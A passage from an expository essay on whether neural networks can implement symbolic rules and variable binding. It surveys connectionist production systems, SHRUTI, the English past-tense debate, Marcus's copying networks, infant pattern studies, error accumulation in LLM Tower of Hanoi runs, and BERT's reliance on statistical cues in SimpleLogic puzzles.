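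In *A Distributed Connectionist Production System*, Touretzky and Hinton (1988) built a network that could bind variables. A production system is a symbolic program with a working memory of facts and if-then rules that add or delete facts. In their version, each fact is a sequence of three letters, such as (F A B). The alphabet has 25 letters, so there are 25³ = 15,625 possible facts.

Touretzky and Hinton used 2,000 units instead of the 15,625 needed to give each fact its own. Each unit responds to 216 different facts, because it accepts any of six letters in each of three positions. The network stores a fact by switching on all the units that respond to it, an average of about 28. An observer can treat a fact as present if at least 75% of its units are active.

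This saves units, but facts can interfere with one another. After the network stores about 20 random facts, some fact it never stored reaches the 75% mark. With very similar facts, such as (F A B), (F A C) and (F A D), this happens after only five. Deleting two facts that closely resemble a stored one leaves the stored one with only 64% of its units on average, so it appears to be gone too.

A symbolic program needs 14 bits to specify one of the 15,625 facts, so 2,000 bits could hold 142 of them with no interference. But the network tolerates damage better. Flipping a few of its units at random doesn't change the facts it appears to hold, whereas one wrong bit in the program's memory changes one fact into another.

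A typical rule adds (G x P) to memory and deletes (x R x) if (x A B) and (x C D) are both present. Suppose the memory contains (F A B), (G A B) and (G C D). Only x = G satisfies both conditions. Two groups of units each select one fact from memory, and a third group of 333 units represents the value of x. The units that represent G support facts beginning with G in both of the other groups, and the selected facts support the units that represent their first letter. Competing units inhibit each other until the network settles on a choice.

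Touretzky and Hinton designed the links so that a correct match satisfies the most constraints. Networks of this type can get stuck in a state that no single change would improve, even though a better state exists. A symbolic matcher would check the possibilities and always find the correct match.

The rules are also very restricted. Each has a single variable, which must come first in both conditions, and only one rule with one value of x can be correct at a time. The rule about height has three variables, and y comes second in one condition and first in the other, so this version of the network couldn't express it. Adding a variable to a symbolic program just means writing another letter, but here it would take more units and a new pattern of links. Touretzky and Hinton admitted that critics might say they had built "a very simple production system in peculiarly inefficient way". They hoped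 that the network's ability to find the best partial match would eventually justify the inefficiency, but had not yet shown that it did.

### Binding variables by timing

*From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning* (Shastri and Ajjanagadde, 1990) described a different solution, a system now known as SHRUTI, and a journal article followed in 1993. Shastri and Ajjanagadde wanted to explain how people draw so many inferences in a few hundred milliseconds while reading a story, even though nerve cells are slow and people know an enormous number of facts.

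SHRUTI has a unit for each individual, such as John or Mary, and a unit for each role in a relation, such as the giver, the recipient and the thing given. Active units fire in a repeating cycle of about 10 milliseconds, and each pulse lasts about 1 millisecond. Two units are bound when they fire at the same point in the cycle. To represent "John gave Mary the book", the giver unit fires in time with John, the recipient unit with Mary and the thing-given unit with the book. If the giver and recipient units swapped times, the same units would represent "Mary gave John the book".

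Rules are links between roles. The rule that whoever receives something owns it consists of one link from recipient to owner and another from thing given to thing owned. A second rule, that owners can sell what they own, links owner to potential seller and thing owned to thing for sale. The bindings then spread automatically, because each role unit fires in time with the unit that drives it.

| Point in the cycle | Firing at the start | Joins after one cycle | Joins after two cycles |
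|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | John, giver | | |
| 4 ms | Mary, recipient | owner | potential seller |
| 7 ms | the book, thing given | thing owned | thing for sale |

The exact times don't matter as long as they are far enough apart. After two cycles, or 20 milliseconds, the network has inferred that Mary owns the book and can sell it. The links work for any individual because they pass on the timing of a pulse rather than a name, so the recipient unit works like a variable whose value is the individual whose unit fires in time with it.

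In SHRUTI, a chain of five rules takes five cycles, however many other rules and facts the network contains, because each rule has its own links and they can all operate at once. If every conclusion triggers ten further rules, a chain of five steps involves 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 rule applications. SHRUTI could carry them out in about 50 milliseconds, provided that each rule concerns a different relation, while a program on a single processor would have to work through them one by one. However, the number of units and links in the network grows in proportion to the number of rules and facts. The speed advantage comes from parallel hardware rather than the absence of symbols, since a symbolic program with a separate processor for each rule could be just as fast.

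SHRUTI has limits that an ordinary symbolic program doesn't share. Pulses of 1 millisecond in a 10-millisecond cycle leave room for at most ten different individuals, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde think about seven is realistic, allowing for noise. The number of bindings has no such limit, because many roles can fire in time with Mary.

The basic system also can't hold two temporary facts about the same relation, whereas a program can add another line to its list. That limit rules out even the simplest height problem, which starts from "Ann is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Cara". The unit for the taller person would have to fire in time with both Ann and Ben, and the unit for the shorter person with both Ben and Cara. But the same pattern would also fit "Ann is taller than Cara" and "Ben is taller than Ben". Permanent facts avoid this problem because each has its own small network,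 and Shastri and Ajjanagadde outline an extension that would allow several temporary facts.

Shastri and Ajjanagadde do not regard the limit on how many individuals their model can handle at once as a weakness, since people also lose track when they have to keep more than about seven in mind. This seems right if the aim is to model quick human reasoning. A program with unlimited memory might give the same answers on small problems, but we would still have to explain why people fail on larger ones.

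### Errors that add up

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one can move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. This recursive rule takes a few lines of code and solves the puzzle for any number of disks in 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

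If a system makes each move correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes the puzzle without an error with probability p raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many moves, but that is enough for only three or four more disks. A system could encode the correct rule and still fail on large puzzles because it occasionally misapplies it.

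Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to language models, including several that write a long chain of thought before answering. They ran 25 attempts at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. With its chain of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, but its accuracy was near zero with about eight or more. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were mostly well below their token limits.

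Shojaee and colleagues then included the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same problem size, which suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out the procedure, not in discovering it.

Accumulating errors explain part of the pattern. With ten disks, Claude's first error often came around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. But it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, and it did much better than that. A constant error rate also wouldn't make the first error come earlier when disks were added, yet with 12 disks Claude failed before move 50. So the chance of an error on each move must have depended on the size of the puzzle.

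A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributes the failures to the test's format, which required the models to list every move. In preliminary tests that asked instead for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models achieved very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

The objection is clearly right for the largest puzzles. With 15 disks, a budget of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move, which isn't enough to write one down. But the token limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where the budget allows about 250 tokens per move, or at ten, where it allows more than 60. The Lua test measures a different ability, because the model only has to state the recursive procedure, which may have appeared many times in its training data, and a conventional interpreter then carries it out. *Rethinking the Illusion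 of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the original test puzzles had no solution. That is a serious flaw, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution for any number of disks.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without a long reasoning phase. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return only the next move and the resulting position.

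For every move, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each answer is correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the chance that the wrong answer is the first to lead by k votes is about ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. With p = 0.999, requiring a lead of two votes gives an error rate of about one in a million per move, so the system would solve the whole puzzle about 35% of the time. Requiring a lead of three cuts the error rate to about one in a billion and raises the chance of success to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

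This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was not entirely true. Some moves led to repeated errors, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to be wrong. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any particular wrong one, so it will not help if a model consistently applies the wrong rule.

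The error rate per move stayed roughly the same as the number of disks increased, unlike in Shojaee and colleagues' results. The comparison is not exact because the models were different, but a likely reason is that each call received only a short prompt, not the text of all the earlier moves. The agents in Qiao and colleagues' proof similarly call a transformer for one step at a time and keep the state outside it.

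The network relied on ordinary code to run the loop, count the votes and pass on the position. It was also inefficient, needing more than three million calls to do what a recursive program does almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code could solve the puzzle, and say they aimed to test whether language models can carry out very long procedures. They also point out that conventional computers appear error-free only because of error correction. On this view, symbolic programs owe much of their reliability to decades of engineering in the computers that run them, and networks could gain some of that reliability by using more computation.

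### What symbolic programs have to search

The recursive program does so well because someone has already worked out the recursion. A general search program given only the legal moves may have to explore every arrangement of the disks. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so 10 disks have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements and 20 disks have about 3.5 billion.

Blocks World, another puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues used, has no such short cut. The aim is to rearrange stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible, and *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* notes that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard. Every known method for such problems takes exponentially long in the worst case. The number of moves in a solution is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but each is easy to choose, whereas a short Blocks World solution can be hard to find.

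General logical inference has the same problem. The obvious way to check whether a conclusion follows from statements about 30 separate facts, each true or false, is to try all 2³⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion. With 50 facts, there are more than a million times as many. Modern programs avoid most of this work on many practical problems, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. If the statements contain variables and quantifiers ("for every x, there is a y"), there is no general limit on how long the search may take.

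Shastri and Ajjanagadde compared a general reasoner that always finishes in time proportional to the length of the inference with a perpetual motion machine. SHRUTI can be fast because it handles only a restricted class of inferences, and a symbolic program could be restricted in the same way. But a network that simulates a general theorem prover step by step must also do all of the prover's search.

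## Did rules and networks generalise alike in the debates of the 1980s and 1990s?

A network and a program can give different answers even on small problems, where both have plenty of memory and time. Most of the arguments about networks in the 1980s and 1990s were about such differences. Psychologists and linguists asked whether a network that had learned from examples would give the same answers to new cases as a rule would, and whether people do. They concentrated on three tasks: forming the past tense of English verbs, copying binary numbers and recognising patterns of syllables.

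### The past tense of English verbs

Regular English verbs add -ed in the past tense. The ending sounds like "t" in *walked*, "d" in *jogged* and an extra syllable in *patted*, depending on the last sound of the verb. Young children often use a few irregular forms correctly, such as *came*, then start saying *comed*, and later return to *came*. They also produce past tenses that they can't have heard. In a 1958 study by Jean Berko, children who had just heard the invented verb *rick* tended to say *ricked*. Many researchers concluded that children learn a rule.

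*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that behaves similarly without storing the rule anywhere. The network takes the sound of a verb's basic form as input and produces the sound of its past tense.

A network with a fixed number of units needs some way to represent words of different lengths. Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, so *came* became start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 possible groups, too many to give each its own unit. They instead used 460 units, each for a combination of features, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the air in the mouth. Each group switched on 16 units. They also switched on most of the units for similar groups, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to similar-sounding verbs.

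Each of the 460 input units had a link to each of the 460 output units, for a total of 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. Rosenblatt's perceptron procedure adjusted the weights whenever an output unit was wrong.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, presenting each verb ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs and went through all 420 another 190 times. Since 80% of the larger set was regular, the weights shifted towards adding -ed. For about 20 rounds, the network favoured forms like *comed* for the common irregular verbs, which it had handled well before. It then recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

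The test used 86 rarer verbs that the network had never seen. It got over 90% of the output features right, but a few wrong features can be enough to spoil a word. The results were more mixed when Rumelhart and McClelland let the network produce any string of sounds. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct form was the only strong response. For another 12 it competed with at least one wrong form, 6 verbs produced only wrong forms, and 6, including *jump* and *warm*, produced no strong response at all. Some of the wrong forms were very odd:

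| New verb | Strong responses |
|---|---|
| map | mapted, mapped |
| sip | sipped, sepped |
| type | typted |
| squat | squated, squat, squawked |
| tour | toureder, toured |
| mail | mailed, membled |

The network gave most of the 14 irregular verbs a regular past tense (*catched*, *digged*), as one would expect from someone who had never heard the right form. It also produced *wept* and *clung* alongside *weeped* and *clinged*, so it had picked up some of the patterns among irregular verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the children in Berko's study weren't perfect either, giving the regular form of invented verbs only 51% of the time. But they accepted that people were unlikely to say *membled*.

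### Pinker and Prince's reply

Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) examined the network in detail and concluded that the past tense is good evidence for rules after all. Much of their case concerned the groups of three sounds that the network used to represent words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same groups, so the network can't distinguish them. *Slit* and *silt* have no groups in common, although they differ only in the order of two sounds.

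The encoding also makes some unnatural rules easy to learn. No language forms the past tense by reversing the verb, turning *brag* into *garb*, for example. But this network can learn reversal as easily as it can learn to leave the verb unchanged, because it only has to link each group ABC to CBA instead of ABC, and both links start with a weight of zero.

Pinker and Prince also objected that the network treats the past tense in isolation. The choice between "t", "d" and an extra syllable also occurs in adjectives such as *hooked*, *horned* and *one-handed*, and plurals and possessives involve a parallel choice between "s" and "z". If each had its own network, children would have to learn the same pattern of voicing about ten times, and it would be a coincidence that the results agreed. Pinker and Prince proposed instead a single rule about which consonants can go together at the end of a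 word, which applies after another rule has added the ending.

Like children, the network began to produce *comed* after it had learned *came*, but this depended on a sudden switch in its training from ten mostly irregular verbs to 420 mostly regular ones. Kirov and Cotterell, in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), cite Pinker and Prince's evidence that children experience no such switch, because the proportion of regular verbs in the speech they hear stays roughly constant.

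According to Kirov and Cotterell, Pinker and Prince estimated that the network preferred the correct form for only about 67% of verbs. That happens to match the 48 out of 72 regular verbs for which the correct form had no strong rival. Including the verbs for which the correct form had a rival raises the score to 60 out of 72, or 83%, while the rule "add -ed" gets all 72 right.

Most of these criticisms seem right about this network, but they don't all apply to networks in general. The problems with *algalgal* and *garb* come from the encoding, and a network can learn several endings at once. Pinker and Prince also had no working model that learned their rules from the same verbs, so they were comparing a network's mistakes with the predictions of a theory.

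### Later networks and invented verbs

Kirov and Cotterell list 13 further networks from the 1990s and 2000. Most replaced the groups of three sounds with separate units for each position in a word, which limited how long a word could be. Some only classified words by the type of ending they take. Others took a word's meaning as input, so they could not inflect words outside their training data.

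Psychologists used invented verbs to study how people generalise. People readily add -ed to a verb even if it sounds like nothing they know. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, cites simulations in which the 1986 network did much worse on such verbs. It gave *fraced* as the past tense of *slace*, *bro* for *ploanth* and *freezled* for *frilg*. A rule applies to *ploanth* simply because it is a verb, whereas the network's output depended on the word's resemblance to verbs from training.

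Pinker and his colleagues proposed that people use a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for irregular ones. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), McClelland and Patterson wrote that, on this account, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it to all kinds of verbs alike, and brain damage should be able to remove it without affecting the irregular forms. They argued that a network account predicts the opposite on each point. Because these predictions concern the pattern of errors as much as their number, a high score on new verbs would not show which account is right.

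Kirov and Cotterell returned to the problem with an encoder-decoder network, a design developed for translation. It reads the sounds of a verb in order and writes the past tense one sound at a time. Words can therefore be of any length, and *algal* and *algalgal* no longer have the same representation. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept back a tenth for the final test. For comparison, they trained a program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules from pairs of verb forms.

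| Verbs | Network | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|
| All training verbs | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Irregular training verbs | 97.6% | 0% |
| All new verbs | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| New regular verbs | 98.9% | 100% |
| New irregular verbs | 28.6% | 0% |

The network was clearly better at learning the exceptions, since the rule learner gave the regular form even for irregular verbs it had been trained on. On new verbs the two were almost equal, with a difference of 0.6 percentage points, or two or three verbs out of about 400. The network's few mistakes on regular verbs included *thun* for *thin* and *traud* for *try*, but it produced no blends like *ated*. When Kirov and Cotterell trained one network on several verb forms at once, it did at least as well, which answers the objection about learning the same pattern ten times.

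Kirov and Cotterell also compared both models with the answers of 24 people whom Albright and Hayes had asked for the past tense of invented verbs such as *rife*, which might become *rifed* or *rofe*. They checked whether the forms that more people produced also ranked higher in each model, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular forms, while the rule learner scored 0.35 and 0.36.

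That advantage didn't hold up well. In 2019 Maria Corkery and two colleagues trained the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting weights, and found that its agreement with people varied from run to run. Even combined, the runs matched people's answers less closely than the older rule-based model did. Networks that do equally well on real verbs can evidently handle invented ones differently, so a single run is weak evidence of how such networks typically behave.

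### Copying a number

For past-tense verbs, it can be hard to say which generalisation is right. Marcus chose a task where people have no doubt. He trained a network to output the same row of binary digits it received, using only numbers ending in 0, and then tested it on numbers ending in 1, where the correct output is still the same row.

Marcus reports that adults he asked informally always continued the pattern, answering 11111 with 11111. He then trained networks with ten input units, ten middle units and ten output units on all the ten-digit numbers ending in 0. The networks learned to copy these numbers, but when given a number ending in 1, they still produced a final 0. In a four-digit version, the network turned 1111 into 1110. Adding middle units, adding layers and changing the learning rate made no difference.

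The reason lies in back-propagation, the usual procedure for training networks with several layers. It changes the weight of a link into an output unit by

learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending unit,

where the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). Consider a four-digit network with no middle layer. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the current example is 0110, and the second and fourth output units are both at 0.4. The target for the second is 1 and the target for the fourth is 0.

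| Link | Error signal | Activity of the sending unit | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second input to second output | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144 | 1 | +0.072 |
| Fourth input to second output | 0.144 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input to fourth output | −0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.096 | 1 | −0.048 |
| Fourth input to fourth output | −0.096 | 0 | 0 |

To copy the last digit, the network needs a strong positive weight on the link from the fourth input to the fourth output. Each update to that weight is multiplied by the fourth input, which is 0 in every training example, so the weight stays at its small random starting value however long training lasts. Training also adjusts the weights from the other inputs to keep the fourth output off. When the network is given 1111, these weights have much more influence than the untrained one, so the last digit comes out as 0.

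A middle layer doesn't solve the problem. The weights from the fourth input to the middle units don't change either, and the middle units learn to switch the fourth output off. The weights into each output unit also depend only on that unit's own errors, so learning to copy the first three digits doesn't train the fourth output to copy anything.

The network had this difficulty with Dan in the height problem. Marcus's further experiments show that it can arise even when the inputs are familiar. He first trained a network to copy all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers, including those ending in 1, so every unit had been used. He then trained it to reverse numbers, using only those ending in 0. It still failed to reverse numbers ending in 1. People, by contrast, can reverse S O C after seeing that W X H becomes H X W, without practising on the new letters.

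Marcus argues that the network's inductive bias differs from people's. He doesn't call its answer wrong, since 1110 fits the examples as well as 1111 does.

### Changing the encoding or the architecture

Critics of Marcus's early drafts suggested several networks that would copy every digit. One has a single input unit and a single output unit, and some other mechanism passes the digits through it one at a time. Since the same link handles every position, a 1 in the last place is no longer a new input. Another represents the whole number as the activity of one unit, which a link of weight 1 copies to the output.

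Marcus agreed that both would work but denied that they were alternatives to symbols. In his view, the one-digit network carries out the instruction "for each digit, copy it", and the single unit is a memory location whose contents the link copies. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had already asked in 1988 whether such a network merely implements a symbolic program. Both designs generalise because they are built to treat every position, or every number, alike, whereas the original network had to learn about each digit separately.

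Another suggestion was to spread each item over shared units, as in the two-unit code that allowed the height network to handle Dan. Marcus replied that a realistic new item will often have some feature that never appeared in training, so the problem returns for that feature. He also argued that shared units make it hard to give more than one answer at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 represent Arthur, 3 and 4 Victoria, 1 and 3 Penny, and 2 and 4 Mike. A network that answers "Arthur and Victoria" switches on all four units, just as it would to answer "Penny and Mike".

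The second reply matters less for a network that can give its answers one after another. The first is harder to avoid, but how often it applies depends on the task and the code. Marcus's argument is therefore strong against networks with separate, independently trained weights for each feature, when the new case depends on a feature that training never used. It doesn't show that every network design will fail, and Marcus himself says that networks with explicit variable binding, such as SHRUTI, can generalise correctly.

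### Seven-month-old infants

Adults who can apply a pattern to entirely new items might have learned to do so at school, so Marcus and three colleagues tested seven-month-old infants in a study published in 1999. *Assessing Generalization in Connectionist and Rule-Based Models Under the Learning Constraint* (Shultz, 2001) describes the study's first experiment. Some infants heard 16 three-word "sentences" with the pattern ABA, such as *ga ti ga* and *li na li*, made from four A words and four B words. Other infants heard sentences with the pattern ABB.

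The researchers then played sentences made of new words. Two followed the ABA pattern (*wo fe wo* and *de ko de*) and two followed ABB (*wo fe fe* and *de ko ko*). The infants paid attention for longer when the pattern differed from the one they had become used to. They couldn't have done this by remembering which words followed which, because they hadn't heard any of the test words before.

Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can represent rules with variables, such as "the third word is the same as the first", and argued that networks without such structure could not reproduce the result. A simple recurrent network with one unit per word would indeed have the same problem as the copying network, because the units for *wo* and *fe* would have untrained weights.

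Several researchers responded with networks that did reproduce the infants' result. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained their network to indicate whether each syllable matched the one before, and it could then tell the two patterns apart in new syllables. Marcus objected that whatever supplied the correct answers during this training was itself applying a rule about sameness. Seidenberg and Elman replied that a regularity in the training signal is not a rule inside the network. They seem right, because any experiment of this type needs labelled examples, and the network still had to extend the labels to new syllables. But it is less clear that infants receive anything like those labels.

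Thomas Shultz and Alan Bale trained a network without labels to reproduce each sentence at its output, and they treated a larger error as corresponding to longer attention. After training on one pattern, the network made larger errors on new sentences with the other pattern, even when the sounds were outside its training range.

Shultz and Bale represented each consonant and vowel by a number for its sonority, or how vowel-like it is, instead of giving each word its own unit. A new word was therefore a new value on units already in use. Marcus had argued that a unit which can take any value acts as a variable, so he could say that this encoding had part of the answer built in. However, his example was a network with a fixed link of weight 1, whereas Shultz and Bale's network had to learn its weights. Shultz reports that the network's middle units came to represent the repeated word and passed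 it on to both of its places in the sentence with similar weights. This looks rather like a variable that occurs twice in a rule, but the network acquired it through training.

So the infants' behaviour doesn't require a rule written in advance. Nor does it show that the ability is innate, because seven-month-olds have already heard a great deal of speech and could have learned to notice repetition. The study does rule out models based only on which particular words occur together.

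### When rules also have to be learned

Comparisons of rules with networks were often uneven, because a researcher wrote the rules by hand while the network had to learn its weights from examples. A fairer test would make both kinds of model learn, or let researchers design both. Shultz points out that networks designed by hand to carry out rules also generalise very well.

In *Answering the Connectionist Challenge* (1993), Charles Ling and Marin Marinov presented a symbolic model that learned the past tense from examples. It built decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about its features. After a further comparison in 1994, Ling concluded that the model generalised to new verbs much better than networks did. This work showed that a symbolic model could learn the task without hand-written rules. It was weaker evidence that symbolic learners are better in general,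 since a differently designed network soon outperformed the model significantly.

Shultz compared a decision-tree program, C4.5, with networks trained by cascade-correlation. C4.5 repeatedly picks the most informative feature for dividing up the examples, and cascade-correlation adds middle units to a network as they are needed. Shultz gave both methods equivalent examples in three areas of child development, including the infant study.

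Another task was Piaget's test of number conservation. A child sees two rows of objects, watches someone stretch, squeeze, add to or take from one row, and says whether one row now has more. Both methods were trained on 420 such problems and tested on 100 new ones. In a simpler task, they picked the larger of two numbers. One version tested them on new pairs from the same range as the training pairs. Another trained them on pairs from 0 to 4 and tested them on pairs from 5 to 9.

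| Task | Network, training | Network, new cases | C4.5, training | C4.5, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation of number | 100% | 95% | 40% | 35% |
| Larger number, same range | 100% | 100% | 75% | 66% |
| Larger number, higher range | 100% | 99% | 56% | 40% |

The networks were better in every case, but C4.5 hadn't learned the training examples properly, so its failure on new cases is hard to interpret. Shultz tried to correct for this by dividing each test score by the training score, which gives 0.95 for the network and 0.87 for C4.5 on conservation. The correction doesn't help much when the scores are so low, because guessing among the three possible answers would get about a third right if they were equally common.

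C4.5 was also poorly suited to comparing numbers. It can test whether x is greater than 5 or y is greater than 7, but not whether x is greater than y. To separate the cases, it has to combine many such tests into a stepped boundary, and the steps end where the training examples do. A network unit can give x a positive weight and y a negative one, and so respond to the difference between them. The resulting boundary is a straight line that continues past the training examples, which is why the network could handle larger numbers after seeing only 0 to 4. The network had the advantage of receiving each number as a single value. With a separate unit for each number, it would have had the problem Marcus described.

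C4.5's rules also have no variables, so the comparison doesn't test programs that learn rules with variables. Shultz acknowledges that other rule learners might find more abstract solutions, and that coding inputs as continuous values helped the networks. He also notes that the program that generalises best isn't necessarily the best model of a child. On conservation, C4.5 scored 100% on old and new problems once its inputs specified which row was longer and which was denser, but it learned rules unlike any that researchers have reported in children. The network reproduced several of children's typical errors, including judging that the longer row has more.

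On the infant task, C4.5 failed in much the same way as Marcus's network. Shultz gave it both ABA and ABB sentences, with each word as a separate symbol. It learned to classify them perfectly by checking the third word: *ga*, *li*, *ni* or *ta* meant ABA, and *ti*, *na*, *gi* or *la* meant ABB. It got nothing right with new words, because *wo* and *fe* were on neither list. Shultz then changed the input to show which of the three words were the same. C4.5 now classified new sentences perfectly after a single example of each pattern, because the new input already contained the rule.

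## If a network can represent a rule, will training find it?

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that some setting of a network's weights would solve every puzzle in a class of simple logic puzzles. They then trained the network on examples of these puzzles. Training produced a different setting, which worked on puzzles like those in the training data but failed on many others. A network's expressivity is what it can compute under some setting of its weights, and its learnability is what it will learn to compute when trained on a realistic set of examples. Proofs of Turing-completeness usually concern only expressivity.

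### Puzzles that BERT could represent

The puzzles, called SimpleLogic, consist of facts, rules and a query. For example:

- **Facts:** Alice is happy. Alice is tired.
- **Rules:** If happy and tired, then quiet. If quiet, then calm. If calm and rich, then famous.
- **Query:** Is Alice calm?

A program can solve this by forward chaining. It looks for rules whose conditions it has already established, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The first round adds "quiet" and the second adds "calm", so the answer is true and the puzzle has a depth of 2. If the query were "famous", the answer would be false, because nothing establishes that Alice is rich, and in SimpleLogic a statement is false unless it can be proved. The puzzles use 5 to 30 adjectives and have depths from 0 to 6.

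Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. In their hand-built version, the first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. They proved that n layers are enough for every puzzle of depth n − 2 or less. The standard BERT has 12 layers, so it can solve puzzles up to depth 10, and the hand-built version made no errors on them.

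They then trained an ordinary BERT on examples. Choosing uniformly from all possible puzzles would give very little variety, since over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. So they generated puzzles in two other ways:

- In Rule-Priority sampling, a program picks the facts, rules and query at random, then works out the answer.
- In Label-Priority sampling, it first decides at random which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules that agree with this.

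Either method can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, so a network that had learned forward chaining should do well on puzzles from both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on puzzles from one method or both.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
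| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-Priority with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Random guessing would get 50%. Training on both kinds of puzzle worked for those two kinds, but a small change to the Label-Priority method brought the failure back. The trained network was therefore not even weakly equivalent to forward chaining over SimpleLogic, although it seemed close to it when tested on the kind of puzzle it was trained on.

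### Cues that stand in for deduction

A network that gets 95% of the hardest puzzles right could be using clues such as the number of rules instead of deducing the answers. SimpleLogic has no "not", so adding a rule can complete a proof but never undo one. In the example, adding "if happy, then rich" makes "famous" provable, but no added rule could make "calm" unprovable. Puzzles with more rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "true". Among the Rule-Priority puzzles, the answer was true for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80, so a network that only counted rules would do much better than chance.

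Zhang and colleagues removed this cue by discarding puzzles until half the answers were true for every number of rules up to 80. The network trained on the original Rule-Priority puzzles got only 88.3% of the balanced ones right at depth 6, down from 95.5%, so it had been relying on the number of rules. Training on balanced puzzles instead raised accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles of that depth from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is still poor. The number of rules explains part of the failure, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other cues, which they did not identify individually.

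Removing several cues at once sharply increases the number of puzzles one has to generate. Among Rule-Priority puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers are true. If the average rule length also falls in a certain narrow range, the figure is 97.5%, or only one false answer in 40. A set balanced between true and false answers can then keep just one puzzle in 20. If the number of rules is also fixed at 58, it can keep only about one in 56.

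Earlier results had looked encouraging. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, had trained transformers to answer questions from facts and rules in English, such as "Big people are rough". The SimpleLogic results showed that high accuracy on such questions was weak evidence that a network had learned to deduce.

### Training on the steps of a proof

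Later researchers trained networks on more than the final answer. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the BERT experiment with similar results, then trained BART, a transformer that can generate text, on proofs. One version generated a whole proof. Another generated only the next rule to apply, and ordinary code applied the rule, updated the facts and ran the model again to get the next rule.

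| Model | Trained on Label-Priority, tested on Rule-Priority | Trained on Rule-Priority, tested on Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, answer only | 75.0% | 84.7% |
| BART, whole proof | 80.6% | 75.2% |
| BART, one step at a time, with code | 99.87% | 99.99% |

The step-by-step version got over 99.8% right on every combination of training and test puzzles. Its rare mistakes included writing "courageous" where the rule said "fearless", presumably because of its earlier training on ordinary text. However, the network had to learn only how to choose the next rule, because the code repeated the step and kept track of the facts. After training on Rule-Priority puzzles, the whole-proof version got only 84.5% of new puzzles of the same kind right, so its results are less informative about shortcuts than they may seem.

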